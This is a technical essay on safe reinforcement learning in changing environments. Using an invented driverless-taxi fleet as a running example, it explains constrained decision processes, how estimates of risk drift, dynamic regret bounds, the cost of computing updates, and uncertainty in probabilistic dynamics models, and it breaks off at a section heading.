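# Predicting the consequences of an agent's decisions in a changing environment: why it is hard for safe reinforcement learning, and why human oversight is hard to sustain

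## What a safe learning agent has to predict, and how environments change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from the consequences of its actions. The program, or agent, observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. It repeats this many thousands of times and shifts towards the actions that have brought the most reward. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the method for tasks that have an obvious goal but no obvious way to reach it, such as winning at chess.

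García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints also matters, during learning, after deployment, or both. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez add that the system needs a correct objective and a way for people to intervene. They regard an emergency stop as mandatory in any real application, but insufficient by itself. An agent that has to avoid harm therefore relies on predictions of its actions' consequences, on a person who can stop it, or on both. Both safeguards become harder to maintain when the environment starts to respond differently.

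In 2012 García and Fernández, in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, asked how an agent could avoid, or at least minimise, the damage its own exploration causes. Their algorithm improved on mediocre but robust starting behaviour in tasks ranging from parking a car to hovering a helicopter. Their 2015 survey sorted safe reinforcement learning methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treated safe exploration, change between training and use, and the shortage of human supervision as separate research problems. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulators, including small samples, safety constraints and hidden or shifting conditions. They found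 little research on algorithms that address all nine together. A follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), supplied a suite of test environments.

### Rewards, costs and limits

The standard mathematical framework is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s,a), and transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), which give the chance that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

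Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis keeps arriving at a junction where the signals have failed. The state is what a taxi's sensors register about its own position and speed and those of the traffic around it. The taxi can cross at once or wait for a wider gap. Harm means that another road user must brake hard. Crossing at once earns a reward of 1 and leads to harm with probability 2%, while waiting earns 0.4 and leads to harm with probability 0.2%. All the numbers about the taxis are invented.

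Reward alone would make the taxis cross at once every time. The constrained Markov decision process, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take from Altman's work of 1999, adds a cost signal c(s,a) and a limit d:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

E stands for the expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose each hard brake has a cost of 1, each arrival is a separate problem, and d is 0.01. If the taxis cross at once with probability q, the expected cost is 0.02q + 0.002(1 − q), which reaches 0.01 when q is about 0.44. The best permitted policy is therefore a mixture, in which the taxis cross at once in about 444 of every 1,000 arrivals and other road users brake hard about ten times.

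Those ten hard brakes satisfy the constraint. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) call this kind of limit soft, because it holds on average, and contrast it with a hard constraint, which the agent must never violate. Under a hard rule against harm, the taxi would have to avoid the junction altogether, since crossing and waiting both carry some risk. Hard rules fit quantities that the agent fully controls, such as its own speed, much better than outcomes that depend partly on chance. This shows in earlier mathematical work on hard limits at every step, which, according to *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023), assumed either that only actions could be unsafe or that each action led to a single known state.

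There is a middle course, which is to limit the probability that any harm occurs during a whole trip. Wachi and colleagues note that this is quite hard to optimise directly, so researchers often replace it with a limit on an expected sum. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a recipe. For a trip with time steps 0 to T and a tolerated probability δ, charge 1 − δ/(T+1) for every step in an unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) for every step in a safe one, and require the expected total to be at most zero. If N is the number of unsafe steps, the charges add up to N − δ, so the requirement becomes E[N] ≤ δ. The probability that N is at least 1 can never exceed E[N], and so the chance of any harm on the trip is at most δ. (This is exact without discounting; with γ slightly below 1 a small error remains.)

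Passing the expected-sum test guarantees that the probability of harm is at most δ, but the converse does not hold. Suppose that one taxi trip in a hundred goes badly wrong and forces ten hard brakes, while the other ninety-nine cause none. The probability of harm on a trip is 1%, well within a δ of 5%, yet E[N] is 0.1, so the expected-sum test fails. A fleet in which every tenth trip causes a single hard brake has the same average cost, so a limit on average cost doesn't distinguish between the two. The people who set the limit should judge which fleet is worse, but they can't see the difference from the average alone.

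In practice, most methods use soft limits. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that most methods for constrained processes use cumulative cost. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) surveys methods for changing environments and finds only two that offer more than soft guarantees. A hard guarantee needs a list of safe states and actions that stays valid for the agent's lifetime, and a changing environment can make any such list wrong.

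### Learning about harm without causing it

The fleet does not know at first that crossing immediately carries a 2% risk of making somebody brake hard. If it learns by trial and error, it needs fifty such crossings on average to see the first hard brake and about 500 to see ten, which is still a small number to base an estimate on. The cost signal stays at zero until somebody has to brake, so an agent that learns only from that signal has to cause the harm to find out how often it does so.

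*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that common exploration rules either choose an action at random now and then or treat untried actions optimistically, and that neither approach takes danger into account. In a video game, a bad action only lowers the score, but a real machine can destroy itself or get into a state it cannot leave. Engineers often hard-code a way to avoid such failures, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid.

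Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that the logs of a working system tend to cover little of what could happen, because its operators kept it within safe bounds, and that violations of safety constraints are likely to be very rare in them. Sometimes nobody has written the constraint down. Some algorithms accept violations during training and aim only for a finished policy that complies. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses the stricter task of satisfying the constraint with probability 1 during training as well. The stricter task is the relevant one when the environment keeps changing, because the agent never quite finishes training.

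One solution is to predict the harm. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual division between model-free and model-based methods. A model-free learner doesn't use p(s′|s,a). It estimates how much reward or cost each action tends to bring in each state, and corrects the estimate after the event. A model-based learner has or fits a dynamics model, a probability distribution over what happens next, and uses it to work out consequences before acting. A model-based taxi can learn from thousands of uneventful trips how quickly it accelerates and how fast other cars close in. It can then calculate that a two-second gap is too short without ever trying one. But the calculation is only as good as the model, and the taxi learns least from uneventful trips about the moment just before a collision. Training in a simulator lets it make some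 of its errors off the street, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues find that a good simulator rarely exists.

The other option is an overseer, a person who can block, correct or approve the agent's actions and who knows that a two-second gap is dangerous without needing a demonstration. An agent can also learn from the actions a person blocks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that the agent may explore too often for anyone to check, or too fast for anyone to judge. It therefore has to recognise which actions are risky enough to refer to a person, and it needs something safe to do while it waits. This is harder for a helicopter than for a taxi, which can usually stop at the line.

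### How environments change

Almost all of these methods assume stationarity, meaning that a given action in a given state always has the same distribution of consequences. Chandak (2022) notes in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems* that this assumption is so basic to current methods that papers often leave it unstated. An environment is non-stationary if the same action in the same observed situation has different outcome probabilities at different times. Researchers classify such changes by their cause, their pace, and the part of the problem they affect.

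Changes can be classified by their cause. A change is passive if it comes from outside the agent, active if the agent's own decisions bring it about, and hybrid if both contribute. Chandak makes this precise by treating the agent's life as a series of decision problems, where T(m, h, m′) is the probability that problem m′ follows problem m after the history of interaction h. The change is passive when T is the same for every h, because the agent's past actions then have no effect on which problem it faces next. The taxis' junction changes passively with the seasons, and actively when drivers learn that the taxis always yield and start to push in front of them.

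A learning agent has to rely on some assumption about the pace of change. As Khetarpal and colleagues explain, an environment that changes arbitrarily gives no consistent signal, which makes learning impossible. A common assumption for gradual change is Lipschitz continuity, which limits the rate of change so that between times t and t′ no quantity may move by more than C|t − t′|, for some constant C. If C is 0.0001 per day, a 2% risk of harm can rise to at most 2.3% in thirty days. Another common assumption is piecewise change, in which the environment stays the same for a while and then changes abruptly, as when a road crew repaints the junction overnight. A third option, the variation budget, caps the total amount of change over a period but doesn't restrict its timing.

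Old conditions can also come back. Coursey and colleagues tested this with a simulated running robot under a speed limit. Every million time steps they removed a leg or repaired the damage, so that the robot met each condition more than once. Existing methods generally failed to keep the robot within the speed limit while retaining its earlier skills. The experimenters signalled each change to the agent, which made the task easier than it would be for a taxi fleet, which would seldom have that help.

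The change may affect the dynamics, the reward, the cost or the limit, and Coursey and colleagues define the problem with a time-varying version of each. If the city halves the permitted rate of hard brakes, d falls from 0.01 to 0.005, and the share of arrivals at which the taxis may cross at once drops from 44% to about 17%. An operator who hears of the new rule can enter it the same day. Constraints can also go out of date without any announcement. Tomashevskiy gives the example of a 40-mile-an-hour limit, set under test conditions, that becomes equally dangerous on a fast highway and off the road. When the dynamics change, usually nobody announces it, and the agent has to work out from its own experience that p(s′|s,a) has changed.

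### Ice that the sensors do not register

Often an environment seems to change although its underlying rules stay the same. Suppose that crossing at once leads to harm 1% of the time on a dry road and 11% of the time on ice, and that the taxis have no sensor for ice. If ice covers the junction at one arrival in ten, the fleet measures an overall risk of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%, the figure used above. A cold spell then raises the share of icy arrivals to six in ten, without changing how tyres behave on ice. The risk of crossing at once is now 7%, in what looks to the taxis like the same situation as before. If they keep to their old policy, and the risk of waiting stays the same, about 32 road users brake hard in 1,000 arrivals, more than three times the limit.

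Khetarpal and colleagues show that any process whose transitions and rewards vary with time is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process, a fixed process whose state includes a variable that the agent cannot observe. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give industrial examples, such as a pump that loses efficiency as unmeasured wear builds up, so that the same command moves less water than it did last year.

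The change of view is useful because an agent can infer what it cannot see. Suppose a taxi's wheels slip in half of all stops on ice and in 1% of stops on a dry road. If they slip on the way to the junction, the probability of ice rises from 10% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%, and the risk of crossing at once rises to about 9.5%, so the taxi should wait. An agent that has learned how ice comes and goes with the temperature could even prepare for the next cold spell. Knowing only a limit on how fast the environment changes would let it predict only that tomorrow will resemble today.

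Chandak warns against expecting too much from this, because algorithms for partially observable problems typically need either repeated episodes that start from the same distribution or a process that settles into a stable long-run pattern. A diabetic patient whose metabolism shifts with age offers neither, because the patient never returns to an earlier age. The difficulty would remain even if the algorithm could observe every hidden variable. The hidden variable may also take values that are absent from past data, as it would if the city resurfaced the junction with a material that none of the taxis had driven on. And if the data come from a policy other than the one under study, even infinitely many records may not be enough to recover the hidden variable reliably without strong assumptions.

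## How much past data can teach when the environment drifts

As the road surface at the taxis' junction wears smooth, each crossing becomes slightly riskier than the one before. The obvious estimate of today's risk is the share of the fleet's last W crossings that forced somebody to brake hard. A large W reduces the effect of chance, but it also includes older crossings, from when the road had more grip.

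### The best length of memory

Let p be the present probability of harm and v the amount by which it changes per crossing. If the crossings are independent, chance gives the estimate a variance of p(1 − p)/W. The average crossing in the window lies about W/2 crossings back, so a steady drift also leaves the estimate behind by vW/2. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of this lag:

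error² ≈ p(1 − p)/W + (vW/2)²

The first term shrinks as W grows, while the second grows with the square of W. Their sum is smallest where the derivative, −p(1 − p)/W² + v²W/2, equals zero, which gives the best window:

W = (2p(1 − p)/v²)^(1/3)

Take p = 1% and v = 10⁻⁶, so that the risk changes by a tenth of its present value in 1,000 crossings. The best window is then about 2,700 crossings, and the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is about 23% of p. Other windows do worse:

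| Window (crossings) | Error from chance, as a share of p | Error from lag, as a share of p | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44% | 3% | 45% |
| 2,700 | 19% | 14% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 50% | 51% |

A fleet with a million crossings on file would do better to average only the last few thousand. It could instead fit a straight line through that window and use the line's value for today. This removes the lag while the drift is steady, but it doubles the random error, and when the drift reverses, the line slopes the wrong way. The formula also needs v, which the fleet rarely knows and would have to estimate from the same records.

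The same trade-off appears when an agent has to learn a whole policy. Chen and Luo (2022), in *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, study an agent that has to reach a goal at the lowest total cost while costs and transition probabilities both change. Their simpler algorithm discards its data at regular intervals. They prove a limit on its losses with one part that shrinks as the intervals get longer and another that grows in proportion to their length. They use separate intervals for costs and transitions because a change in the transition probabilities can do more damage than an equal change in the costs. A taxi fleet might therefore need to keep data on how likely a hard brake is for a different length of time than data on how much each one matters.

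### Why rare harms are the hardest to track

Now suppose the harm is a collision, with p = 0.01% and v = 10⁻⁸, so the risk still changes by a tenth of its value in 1,000 crossings. The best window grows to about 12,600 crossings, but at the present risk it contains only 1.3 collisions on average, and more than a quarter of windows that long contain none. The formula gives an error of 109% of p, which is larger than the 100% error from ignoring the data and always estimating zero.

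The formula is only rough here, because a risk that had been rising by 10⁻⁸ per crossing would have been zero 10,000 crossings ago, which is inside the window. If we account for how p changes within the window, the error is about 80% of p if the risk has been rising and 130% if it has been falling. In both cases, the collision record is nearly useless for estimating today's risk.

When p is small, the relative error at the best window is about √(1.5/n), where n is the expected number of harmful events in the window. For hard brakes, n was 27. If the proportional drift stays the same, the relative error is about 4.6 times as large (the cube root of 100) for a harm that is a hundred times rarer, such as a collision. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 150 events, so the drift would have to be 13 times slower for hard brakes and 1,300 times slower for collisions.

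A longer record of collisions can't solve this, so the fleet needs information from elsewhere, such as other fleets' records. If a hundred fleets of the same size work under the same conditions and pool their records, the risk changes only a hundredth as much per recorded crossing, and the error on collisions falls to a little under a quarter of p. But fleets in different cities drive on different road surfaces, so pooling their records would mix different risks.

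Near misses are another source of data. Suppose one hard brake in a hundred ends in a collision. The fleet can then estimate the rate of hard brakes with an error of 23% and divide by 100 to estimate the collision rate. This works as long as the ratio holds, but ice may change the ratio too, and the fleet could detect that only from collisions.

Physical knowledge also helps, because a dynamics model can learn from uneventful trips. Braking distance grows with the square of speed and shrinks as grip improves, so a fleet that measures grip whenever a taxi brakes can update its risk estimate as the road wears. A simulator can then run thousands of crossings at the measured grip. More runs reduce random error but don't correct errors in the simulator itself, such as a wrong assumption about how other drivers react. All of these remedies replace missing data with assumptions, and the fleet's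 operator has to check whether those assumptions still hold as conditions change.

### Total change and dynamic regret

To extend this reasoning from one probability to a whole decision problem, researchers need a measure of how much the environment changes and a measure of how much the agent loses. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, divide the agent's life into M episodes, such as trips, of H steps each, which makes T = MH steps in all. For every step h they take the largest change in expected reward from one episode to the next, over all states and actions, add the largest change in transition probabilities, and sum the results:

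Δ = Σₘ Σₕ ( maxₛ,ₐ |rₕᵐ⁺¹(s,a) − rₕᵐ(s,a)| + maxₛ,ₐ Σₛ′ |pₕᵐ⁺¹(s′|s,a) − pₕᵐ(s′|s,a)| )

The variation budget is a cap on this total, and the formulas below also use Δ for the cap. In the cold spell described earlier, the risk of crossing at once rose from 2% to 7%. One outcome became 0.05 more likely and another 0.05 less likely, which adds 0.1 to Δ. The thaw adds another 0.1. Ten cold spells, each followed by a thaw, bring the total to 2, although the junction has only been in two conditions. An agent that remembered both conditions could cope well, but Δ rises by the same amount with each change whether or not the agent has seen the new condition before.

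Regret is the reward an agent misses compared with some benchmark. Static regret uses the single policy that does best over the whole period, which is a weak benchmark if the road is icy half the time. Dynamic regret uses the best policy for each episode:

dynamic regret = Σₘ (V*ₘ − Vₘ)

Here V*ₘ is the expected total reward of the best policy for episode m, and Vₘ is that of the policy the agent followed.

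The window calculation already suggests how dynamic regret should grow. At the best window, the typical error is proportional to the cube root of v. Suppose the total change is spread evenly, so that v = Δ/T, and each step costs the agent about as much reward as its estimate is off. Then T steps cost about T(Δ/T)^(1/3) = Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3). Mao and colleagues prove a bound with exactly these powers for their algorithm RestartQ-UCB. With high probability its dynamic regret is at most of the order

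S^(1/3) A^(1/3) Δ^(1/3) H T^(2/3)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, and logarithmic factors are left out.

RestartQ-UCB estimates the total future reward for every action in every state. All the estimates start at the highest possible value, so the agent tries each action until experience lowers that action's estimate. The algorithm resets the estimates at intervals proportional to (T/Δ)^(2/3), the same power of the drift as in the best window. Every restart makes the agent try all its actions again, including harmful ones, but dynamic regret as defined here counts only lost reward. A later section covers algorithms that combine a variation budget with a safety constraint.

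Dividing the bound by T limits the average loss per step to about H(SAΔ/T)^(1/3). This bound approaches zero only if the total change, Δ, grows more slowly than T. If the environment changes at a constant rate, Δ grows in proportion to T, and the bound stays the same however long the agent learns. Because of the cube root, the environment must change eight times more slowly to halve the bound. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With 100 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode, this takes about 200,000 steps for each unit of Δ, even before counting constants and logarithms.

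Mao and colleagues also prove that every algorithm must, in some environment, incur dynamic regret of order S^(1/3)A^(1/3)Δ^(1/3)H^(2/3)T^(2/3). This lower bound differs from the upper bound only by a factor of H^(1/3) and logarithms, so no algorithm can improve the guarantee by more than that. Chen and Luo describe the construction as an environment that stays fixed for a while, with one slightly better state hidden among many, and then changes, so that the agent has to search again. For goal-oriented problems, they prove a lower bound with the same powers of total change and time, and give an algorithm that matches it up to logarithms. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) state in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that when change is gradual but the amount per step never falls below some positive level, even the best possible regret grows in proportion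 to time.

Restarting from nothing still discards more information than necessary. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial restart, which keeps each old estimate and raises it only by the largest amount that the true value could have changed, given Δ. Old data therefore still limit which values are plausible, even after they stop being accurate. The paper also tests restarts that depend on recent reward instead of a schedule, and restarts of selected estimates only. In simulations, these modifications reduced dynamic regret relative to RestartQ-UCB by 74% in randomly generated environments and by 91% in a benchmark designed to be hard to explore.

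The same measures work for agents that learn a dynamics model. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) puts a variation budget on the dynamics, which limits the sum of the distances between the dynamics of consecutive episodes.

### What it costs not to know Δ

RestartQ-UCB's schedule and partial restarts both depend on Δ, which an operator can't supply without knowing how often the junction will ice over. Mao and colleagues therefore add a second layer, which divides the run into phases, tries a different restart frequency in each, and shifts towards those that have brought the most reward. This adds a term of order H^(3/4)T^(3/4) to the regret bound. Ignoring S, A and H, the new term is larger than the original one whenever Δ is below T^(1/4), which is 100 for a hundred million steps. Not knowing Δ therefore increases the bound by the largest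 proportion when the environment changes little. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) uses the same method for an algorithm that adjusts its policy directly.

In 2021 Wei and Luo published MASTER, a method intended to remove this extra loss. It runs copies of an ordinary learning algorithm over many time spans and restarts when the rewards fall short of what a stable environment would allow. Its bound on the loss had the best possible order without requiring knowledge of Δ. Gerogiannis and colleagues then calculated that, even under the most favourable assumptions, its tests need at least 1.24 billion steps before they can trigger a restart. They also found that the bound exceeds T, the most any agent could lose, for every period up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps.

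In *DARLING* (2026), Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli go further and report an error in MASTER's proof that, to their knowledge, nobody can repair. MASTER schedules its copies by independent random draws. According to them, a central lemma conditions on an event that changes the probabilities of those draws, but still calculates with the original probabilities. The bound could still be true, since another proof might exist. The reported error also needs an independent check. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim, but it shares three authors with *DARLING*. Whether the bound holds also matters for Chen and Luo's algorithm for unknown change, which is built on MASTER.

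DARLING doesn't need the number, timing or size of the changes, but it covers only environments that change abruptly and stay the same in between. For N changes, its regret grows with √(NT), which matches a new lower bound up to logarithms when the numbers of states and actions are finite. The changes must be far enough apart, and the agent must have some chance of visiting the states where they happen. The second condition is hard to meet safely because DARLING looks for changes by running occasional episodes of random actions, which a taxi fleet couldn't do at a busy junction. The guarantees in the 2026 paper on bandits, which are decision problems with a single state, also hold only for detectable and well-separated changes.

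An agent would need to keep checking its options even if every observation were exact. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) analyses a choice among A options over T rounds, where B limits the total change in expected reward. With noisy rewards, the unavoidable regret contains a term that, at the highest possible noise, is of order (AB)^(1/3)T^(2/3), which has the familiar powers. With no noise and B of at least 1, regret of order √(ABT) is still unavoidable, up to the trivial limit of T. Trying an option then reveals its current value exactly, but an option the agent hasn't tried recently may have improved.

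A small known limit B on change saves much of this effort. An option that trails the best one by more than 2B can never overtake it, so the agent can drop it after one look. An agent without a valid B can't justify dropping options this way. Zhang proves that a single policy meant for every possible B must, in the worst noise-free case, do worse than policies that are given B by a factor of order (T/A)^(1/4). With A = 10 options and T = 1,000,000 rounds, this factor is about 18, up to a constant. It is still not known how best to schedule the checks when the budgets are unknown and the noise is low.

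The difficulty is worse for an agent that has to avoid harm. If the fleet stops crossing at once in winter, it collects no new data on such crossings, and the data in its window only gets older. To learn from direct experience that the risk has fallen in spring, the taxis would have to start crossing again before they knew it was safe.

### When the agent knows exactly what changed

Even if somebody tells the agent exactly which probabilities have changed, it still has to work out what the change means for its plans. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) study how much computation this takes in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*. They start with a problem the agent has already solved and make the smallest possible change, moving probability from one next state to another for a single action in a single state. The agent only has to maintain a good approximation of the best total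 reward it can expect from the starting state, without listing its new action for every state.

Their theorem is that, over a long sequence of such changes, no algorithm can do this in substantially fewer than SAH operations per change in the worst case. The exact bound is (SAH)^(1−o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. For a million states, ten actions and a hundred steps, SAH is a billion. Even though each change alters only two numbers, working out its consequences can take nearly as much computation as reading through the entire problem.

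The result depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions. The conjecture states that no algorithm stays substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ settings as each condition is allowed to involve more variables. It is stronger than P ≠ NP, and it implies that certain problems we can already solve fairly fast cannot be solved much faster.

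One of these problems is about sets. Given n sets B₁, …, Bₙ and n sets C₁, …, Cₙ, all drawn from a small pool of elements, the task is to decide whether some C lies entirely inside some B or every overlap is tiny. Under the conjecture, this takes close to n² operations. Papadimitriou and Peng translate it into a decision problem for an agent, which picks one of the B sets and lands on a random element of it. If that element is also in the current C, the agent moves to a state that gives reward. Otherwise it tries again. If C has 5 elements, all inside a B of 20, each try succeeds with probability 25%, and at least one of four tries succeeds with probability 68%. If every overlap is tiny, all four tries almost always fail. A good approximation of the best expected reward is therefore enough to tell whether some B contains the current C.

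The environment then changes so that the next C replaces the previous one. Because there are few possible elements, each replacement needs few elementary changes, so presenting all n C sets takes only slightly more than n changes. If an algorithm could update its answer in far fewer than n operations per change, it would solve the set problem in far fewer than n² operations, contradicting the conjecture. This basic version gives a lower bound close to S, and spreading the sets over actions and steps too raises it to SAH.

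This result is for a deliberately difficult worst case, and it averages over many changes, so individual updates may take little computation. An icy junction, for example, affects the trips that pass through it but may leave most other plans unchanged. Papadimitriou and Peng write that worst-case results are never the last word in deep learning, and they treat theirs as a warning. Their theorem assumes that the algorithm handles each state separately. Large systems use function approximation, in which one formula, such as a neural network, covers many states at once. Papadimitriou and Peng only conjecture a similar result for these systems.

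Adding a new action to a state takes much less computation than changing an existing one. Their algorithm keeps the answer within an error ε using on the order of H⁵/ε³ operations per addition, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. A new action can raise the best achievable reward from a state but can't lower it, since the agent is free to ignore the action. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each of H steps, that value can rise by at most H in total. The algorithm passes a rise on to other states only when it exceeds ε/4H, which can happen at most 4H²/ε times for each state. This limit doesn't apply when existing actions change, because values can then rise and fall repeatedly. Opening a new lane at the junction therefore requires relatively little computation, while ice can require much more because it changes an existing action by making it more dangerous.

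Papadimitriou and Peng suggest exploring a little after each change and restarting from scratch once the benefits diminish. That may save computation, but if the agent also discards its records, it loses the few recorded collisions it could have used to estimate the risk.

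## Probabilistic models of what an action will do, and why they are overconfident after a change

The calculations so far were mostly about a single number, such as the risk of one kind of crossing. An agent that plans ahead needs a whole dynamics model and must know how far to rely on the model's predictions. Suppose a taxi brakes from 30 km/h and the model predicts a stopping distance of 12 metres, give or take half a metre, because tyres, load and road surface differ from one stop to the next. This half-metre is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains however much data the fleet collects. If the taxis have hardly ever braked on gravel, the prediction for gravel could be wrong by several metres. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and a few more stops on gravel would correct the prediction.

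If θ stands for everything the model has to learn about the dynamics and y for the outcome, the variance of a prediction splits exactly into these two parts:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ])

The aleatoric part, E[Var(y | θ)], is the average randomness that would remain if we knew θ. The epistemic part, Var(E[y | θ]), measures how much the mean prediction moves as θ ranges over its plausible values. A taxi has to leave room for both, but only the epistemic part shrinks with experience.

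### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the values of an unknown function at any set of inputs as jointly normal, and a formula called a kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at inputs x and x′. Nearby inputs usually have a high covariance, so an observation at one is informative about the other. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use one Gaussian process for each coordinate of the state. The input x consists of the current state and the action, and the output is the coordinate's next value. Once the agent has recorded some transitions, the mean and variance for a new input are

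μ(x) = μ₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ(K + σ_w²I)⁻¹(y − μ₀)

σ²(x) = k(x,x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ_w²I)⁻¹k(x)

Here y lists the recorded outcomes, and μ₀ is the prediction before any data, which might come from a simulator. The vector k(x) holds the covariances between the new input and the recorded ones, the matrix K holds the covariances among the recorded inputs, I is the identity matrix, and σ_w² is the variance of the noise in each transition. The next value has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x) + σ_w², where σ²(x) is the epistemic part and σ_w² is the aleatoric part.

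Suppose the only input is speed, the prior variance is 1, and the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/2l²) with l = 10 km/h. A noiseless test stop from 30 km/h removes 78% of the variance at 35 km/h but almost none at 60 km/h. A cautious agent needs this behavior, because the variance stays high at speeds far from any the fleet has tested.

Vignola and colleagues rely on a theorem which guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies within β·σ(x) of μ(x) at every input and after every episode, where β is a factor they can calculate. The theorem assumes that the true function never changes and that it fits the kernel well enough.

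After a change, the guarantee no longer holds, but σ² does not reflect this. The outcomes y appear in the formula for the mean but not the variance. Unless someone refits the kernel and the noise level, σ²(x) depends only on where the fleet has braked. A stop that takes 25 metres on unseen ice therefore reduces σ² by exactly as much as a stop that takes the predicted 12.

### Ensembles of neural networks

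Gaussian processes become slow as records accumulate, so agents with a lot of data usually rely on neural networks. In a probabilistic ensemble, several networks learn from the same kind of records but start from different random weights. Each takes in the state and the action and returns the mean and variance of a normal distribution over the next state. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, describe the usual reading, in which the variance from each network represents aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement among networks represents epistemic uncertainty. For M networks with means μᵢ, variances σᵢ² and average mean μ̄, the variance again splits in two:

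Var(y) = (1/M) Σ σᵢ² + (1/M) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

Suppose five networks predict stopping distances of 12.0, 12.2, 11.9, 12.1 and 11.8 metres on an ordinary road, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The standard deviation between the five predictions is only 0.14 metres, so almost all the uncertainty is aleatoric. On gravel, which the records don't cover, they might predict 9, 16, 12, 20 and 13 metres. The standard deviation between predictions rises to 3.7 metres, so the taxi can slow down in advance.

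The split is less reliable for agents that rely on camera images. Their models usually compress each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predict how those numbers change. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that the variance from one widely used latent model does not match the real randomness of the dynamics. Its method therefore ignores that variance and trains a separate small ensemble to measure epistemic uncertainty.

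### Models that infer a hidden context

When a taxi's wheels slipped in an earlier example, Bayes' rule raised the probability of ice from 10% to 85%. Somebody had to supply the probabilities for that calculation. A context model learns to make the same kind of inference from data. Besides the state and the action, it takes in a context C, the transitions the agent has just experienced. One part of the model turns C into a distribution q(z | C) over a hidden variable z, which might come to represent something like grip. Another part predicts the next state for a given z:

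p(s′ | s, a, C) = ∫ p(s′ | s, a, z) q(z | C) dz

The spread of q(z | C) represents epistemic uncertainty about the current conditions, and it narrows as the agent observes more transitions. The spread of p(s′ | s, a, z) for a fixed z represents aleatoric uncertainty. Neither accounts for the possibility that the current conditions never appeared in training.

An early attempt to combine this with safety constraints came from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*. They add two predictions together. A prior model, which they train in a simulator under fixed conditions, ignores the context. A disturbance model uses the context to predict the prior model's error. Because unsafe records are rare, each round of training puts all those in the batch among the outcomes that the network has to predict, and then adds safe records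 at random. The planner checks each plan against both the combined model and the prior model alone. (A later section covers such rules for choosing actions.)

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, with ten runs per experiment. In the first, a cart had to swing a pole upright without letting it pass certain angles. The length of the pole and the masses of the pole and cart were all 0.6 during pre-training. The experimenters then chose a new value for each, between 0.2 and 1.0, before every episode. In the second task, a robot arm delivered medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient, whose head moved differently each time.

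The method had higher returns and fewer violations than a competitor that retrained its network at every step. An ensemble planner without context did best in most tests early in training but then stopped improving. Also checking plans against the prior model reduced violations considerably with little loss of reward. The remaining violations in the pole task occurred mostly at the extremes of the range, where the dynamics differed most from pre-training. In the feeding task, they occurred mostly when the patient's head moved forward quickly.

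These results depend on the agent knowing in advance which states and actions are safe, and on the dynamics changing only between episodes. A taxi fleet could not assume either. If a road iced over during a trip, the context would contain both dry and icy transitions. The encoder averages over the context, so it might infer a medium grip that the taxi never experienced.

### What happens to a confident estimate when the rate jumps

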